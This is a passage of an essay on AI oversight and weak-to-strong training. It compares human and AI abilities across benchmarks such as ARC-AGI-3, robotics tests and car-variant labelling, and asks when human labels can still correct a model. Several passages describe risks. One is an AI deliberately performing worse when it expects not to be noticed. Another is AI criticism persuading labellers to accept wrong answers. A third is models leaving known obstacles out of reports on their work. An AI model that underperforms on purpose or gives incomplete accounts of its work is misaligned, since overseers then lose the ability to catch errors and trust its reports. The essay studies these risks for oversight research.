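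Ansh also suggests that developers could use people's uneven strengths by training an AI on hard problems in fields where people can label answers reliably, in the hope that what it learns carries over to safety research. For example, designing secure cryptography may be as hard as AI safety research, but people have worked on it for much longer and may be better able to evaluate the results. Ansh expects this kind of transfer to be easier than generalizing from easy problems to hard ones, but offers this as an intuition. Transfer may fail, as it did in the experiments where changing a problem's representation prevented it.

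One commenter objects that weak-to-strong training would be less reliable than assisted oversight if the AI deliberately behaved worse whenever it expected people not to notice. Ansh likewise sees no clear way to become confident that weak-to-strong methods would work on such a model.

Combining AI criticism with confidence-based training has a problem even when the AI is honest, because assistance can make people more confident while reducing the number of AI errors they correct. Keeping only their confident labels could then favour those the AI had persuaded them to give, and a confidence loss would preserve the student's answer in many of the remaining disagreements. Researchers could test this by collecting each person's label before and after the AI's criticism, training one student on each set, and comparing the students on items where only the person was originally right.

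## Where people still outperform AI systems, and by how much

An overseer's labels can correct a student model only on items that she gets right and the student gets wrong, and those items change with each new model. At the end of 2026, people still outperform AI systems on some tasks and trail them on others. But some human leads that looked secure in the spring have disappeared, and few of the remaining ones were measured in tests of labelling.

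### Domains, demands and single scores

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures an AI system's ability profile by scoring it against people in ten cognitive domains. The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of human ability tests. Each domain is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means that the system matches a well-educated adult in all ten.

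| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but none of the gain came from the last three domains. Storing memories here means retaining what one learns from recent experience, such as a client's preferences from last month. GPT-5 is over a year old, so the gaps may have changed.

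The scale also stops at ten points, so a model that matches an educated adult at mathematics gets the same score as one that solves research problems. The scores therefore show where people lead but not how far the AI leads elsewhere.

A second approach rates the questions instead of the test-takers. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduces a set of questions called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. As *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes it, the method works like this:

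1. Written rubrics define levels of demand for each kind of reasoning or knowledge.
2. Researchers apply the rubrics to questions from public benchmarks, which gives every question a demand profile.
3. They run a model on the questions and relate its successes and failures to the demand levels.
4. They use that pattern to predict whether the model will succeed on a new question.

Because the levels come from rubrics, they don't depend on who takes the test. Kordi and colleagues' difficulty scores, by contrast, came from language models' own results and would shift with a different set of models. In principle, one could give the housing office's caseworker and the student the same questions and compare them at each level of each demand. But the rubrics describe what a fully competent solver needs to answer the prompt. The prompt doesn't include what an applicant told the caseworker in an interview,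 so her biggest advantage would not appear on any of the scales.

The third option is a single index. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights in the ten-domain score. A system with 90% for speed and nothing for storing memories would earn nine points towards general intelligence, although it could not retain anything from one session to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) varies an exponent, p, that controls how much a strong domain can make up for a weak one. The standard formula for an average of this kind is

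index = [(x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

where each x is the score in one domain. With p at 1, this is the ordinary average, 57% for GPT-5. With p at 0.5 it is 49%, and it falls to zero as p approaches zero, because GPT-5 has a zero in one domain. A low p therefore penalises a severe weakness, but the result still doesn't say which domain is weak, and an office can't route claims without knowing that.

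A single score can leave out important weaknesses in a model. The research firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an intelligence index. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that leading models tied at 62 on this index in November 2026 when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ran below its maximum setting. Yet he found that one of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgement, informed by other users' reports, not a measurement. If he is right, the index does not reflect the weakness that matters most to someone overseeing the model.

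### A human lead that closed in six months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of what people can learn and AI can't. When the foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) in March, people could solve every game and the best AI model scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

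The human and AI percentages measure different things, so the first September score does not show a 37-point human lead. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that "100%" means at least two people completed each game, usually out of about ten who tried. The designers guaranteed this result by removing or revising any game that proved too hard. In the published table for the 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. Each person had a single try, and sessions allowed roughly ten minutes per game.

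The AI's percentage measures how few actions it needed on each level, compared with the median person who completed that level. At its highest effort setting in the second set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI could finish the games, but this proved wrong within six months.

The human figure is also a reason for caution about oversight. A claim that people can do something often means that at least one person in a group can, but the housing office may have only one caseworker, and she could be unable to do some tasks that other people can.

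The two AI scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Switching to it raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 17.5% to 98% at a low effort setting.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the two settings on. Eight of 11 people had finished it. Without the test using those settings, readers could have mistaken a limitation of the software for a large human advantage.

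ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing different companies' models on equal terms. The set-up an overseer will face in practice is better for comparing a model with that overseer. ARC Prize doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence, because the games, unlike much real work, have fixed rules and definite goals.

Mathematics benchmarks have little room left to show progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for the company's own model on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that very few people could solve. Most overseers are so far behind the model on such problems that they would need specialist help even to check an answer.

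### Robots, teams and car parts

Physical work shows most clearly where people still outperform AI systems. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that Artificial Analysis had nine AI models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot in November 2026. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71 out of 100 and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It could play a toy piano, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the models placed only five dishes in total across 90 dishwasher trials. All nine steered the robot through a warehouse perfectly, so their weakness was mainly in grasping things.

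The article gives no human score, though most adults can load a dishwasher. It also describes a separate experiment in which Astra stood bottles upright in five of ten attempts, then in all ten after a change to the robot's control software. As with the puzzle games, part of the apparent gap between people and the model was due to something other than the model.

Teamwork seems to be another human strength. Skillprint's *Which AI Collaborates Best with Humans?* (2026) describes a platform game in which a virtual rope tied the players together. Teams of people won 84% of 25 games, and teams of AI models won 14% of 800. The difference is too large to be luck, even with so few human games. But the source is a company's press release about its own evaluation product. The game also tests timing and perception, so poor coordination may not explain the whole difference.

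The most relevant case for labelling is less glamorous. The car-repair company Partly (2026) compared its specialised model, Interpreter 3, with general AI models and human experts at identifying the exact variant of a car. This is a labelling task, and the results suggest a large reversed gap:

| | Exact variant identified |
|---|---|
| Best general AI model | 20% |
| Human experts, first choice | 93% |
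| Interpreter 3 | 95% |

The experts were 73 points ahead of the general model but slightly behind Interpreter 3, which the company Partly built for the job. Partly wants to sell Interpreter 3 and ran the comparison itself, so the exact numbers deserve caution. The general models had the vehicle's identification number and the open web. Interpreter 3 also had data licensed from manufacturers, which plausibly explains why it did better than they did. Much of the experts' lead over the general model may therefore have come from information and practice that a company could supply to an AI.

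### Agents that do the work and people who judge it

Tests of longer work are harder to use for comparing people with AI. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports on a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, in which AI agents completed about a quarter of realistic work tasks. That success rate is low, but measuring the gap also requires a human success rate under the same conditions, and people might fail many of the tasks too.

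Two case studies of AI research bear more directly on oversight. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. The human advantage was in judging whether the research was good enough, which is the kind of label a supervisor provides. Two cases can't establish how common this is, and the judges knew the questions unusually well because they had worked on them. An overseer without that experience might have accepted the results.

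Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The agents were therefore not yet independent, but people were not necessarily better at the research. A person might have corrected a mistake or supplied a missing fact, which would help a student model learn, or might only have approved the next step, which would not.

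People can also be kept on a task out of caution, so their presence doesn't prove that they outperform AI systems at it. Arvind Narayanan argues in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that the consequences of errors explain much of the difference between areas where agents work well and areas where they don't. A research summary is still useful if it contains a mistake, but a shopping agent that makes a mistake may spend someone's money. A company could reasonably keep people in charge of purchases even if they made mistakes as often as the agent.

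### Will the unevenness last?

Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, gives four reasons to expect AI to remain uneven:

- **Feedback:** reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Nobody can check a business strategy until years later.
- **Context:** some jobs depend on information that is hard to put into a prompt. A colleague of hers who manages research grants has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to call for an exception.
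- **Adversaries:** an AI that helps a scientist works among people who want it to succeed, whereas one that deals with the public may meet people trying to trick it.
- **Physical work:** even advice that a scientist could give over a video call may rest on decades of handling equipment.

Toner claims that AI will gain different abilities at different times, and that the order will matter. She does not claim that any of this is permanently beyond AI.

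Ethan Mollick, in *The Shape of AI* (December 2025), adds that a small weakness in an AI system can mean an otherwise automated process still needs a person. In one study, a system built on GPT-4.1 reproduced 12 reviews of medical evidence in two days, which would take about 12 years of human work, and it was more accurate than the human reviewers. However, it could not email researchers to ask for unpublished data. This caused less than 1% of the errors, but a person still had to deal with them.

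Mollick also describes the opposing view of the writer Tomas Pueyo, who expects AI's growth to outpace its unevenness. Human ability is roughly fixed, so an AI that keeps improving could eventually pass people even at the things it does worst. Suppose a person makes errors on 15% of items in each of two skills, while an AI makes errors on 2% in one and 40% in the other. If the AI's error rates halve twice, they fall to 0.5% and 10%. The AI still makes 20 times as many errors in its weaker skill as in its stronger one, but the person no longer leads in either. In Gans's model, more knowledge also makes the AI more reliable without making it relatively less jagged.

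Lasting unevenness in an AI's skills helps oversight only if its weakest skills stay below the overseer's level. That requires some errors to fall much more slowly than others. Toner's reasons are relevant here because training has less to work with where there is no quick feedback, and better reasoning may not replace information the AI lacks.

ARC-AGI-3 supports Pueyo's view, but it is a favourable case because a game gives clear feedback and the player can discover everything needed to win. Mollick himself expects sudden jumps in ability when developers fix the one component that was holding a system back. For example, AI had long been able to write the content of slides, but it could suddenly make good slides once image generation improved.

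Progress can also reverse. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, according to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Mowshowitz nevertheless thought that trouble understanding what users want had returned after seeming to be over, and in *AI #197*, from early December, he concluded that the model had become less useful in many ways. An office that in September stopped asking people what users wanted might have needed to ask them again in November.

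The gaps may also be getting harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick wrote that Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" generally intelligent by his definition, and that its unevenness no longer took the form of simple errors or invented facts. That would make routing harder, because it works only if someone can recognise the items that people judge better.

### Doing a task and labelling it

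In some tasks, such as identifying a car, doing the task produces the label, so an expert is equally accurate at both. For most tasks in current benchmarks, a person's skill at doing the task differs from her skill at labelling it. Someone who failed a puzzle game could still watch a replay and see whether the AI finished it, while a good programmer may miss a subtle fault in code that she would have written correctly herself.

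When a person checks an AI's answers, three numbers determine whether her verdicts are better than simply accepting everything: the AI's accuracy a, the share r of its wrong answers that she rejects, and the share f of its right answers that she also rejects. Her verdicts are more accurate if

(1 − a) × r > a × f

Suppose a human overseer rejects 40% of an AI's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. If the AI is right 60% of the time, her verdicts are correct on 73% of items, 13 points better than accepting everything. If the AI improves to 90%, her verdicts are correct on 89.5%, slightly worse than accepting everything. She checks as well as before, but she has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to reject by mistake. Her verdicts are more accurate than accepting everything only when the AI's accuracy is below about 89%.

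In practice r may also fall, since people often accept wrong answers that come with convincing explanations. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's safety documentation for the two models, notes that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A person who reads only the report would then approve work she would have rejected had she known about the obstacle.

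The measured human leads differ in how much they would help a labeller:

| Human lead | Relevance to labelling |
|---|---|
| Identifying cars | Direct, because the answer is the label |
| Judging research | Direct, but from only two cases |
| Remembering earlier events | Likely to help when the right label depends on them, but untested |
| Handling objects | Slight, because almost anyone can see whether a dish is in the rack |
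| Winning a team game | Unclear, because the test did not ask players to judge one another |

Fact-checking is a leading example of a task where people still outperform AI systems. In the study by Jain and colleagues, people were more accurate than the AI on the sentences where it had low confidence.

Even an expert's label is not always a sound basis for training. Partly also compared AI suggestions for work missing from a repair plan. It reports that experienced estimators rarely agree on what is missing. It scored the suggestions by whether the repair shop later added the same work. Of Interpreter 3's suggestions, 37% matched, compared with 17% for the best general model. The shop's decision is a convenient standard, but a shop can overlook a necessary repair or add an unnecessary one.

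If Toner is right that AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check, people will keep their leads longest where answers are hard to check. An office would also struggle to audit its caseworker's labels in those areas, and without an audit it can't tell whether the caseworker is more accurate than the AI or just confident.

Some of the skills that matter most for oversight have no good measurement. The tests above do not compare people with AI at recognising what a particular client meant, noticing what a report omits, or remembering over several months why a team made a decision. Researchers could test the first by asking project managers and an AI to judge finished software and scoring their judgments against the client's. Giving the AI the notes from the client meetings in half the cases would show whether any advantage the managers had came from better judgment or just from having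 more information.
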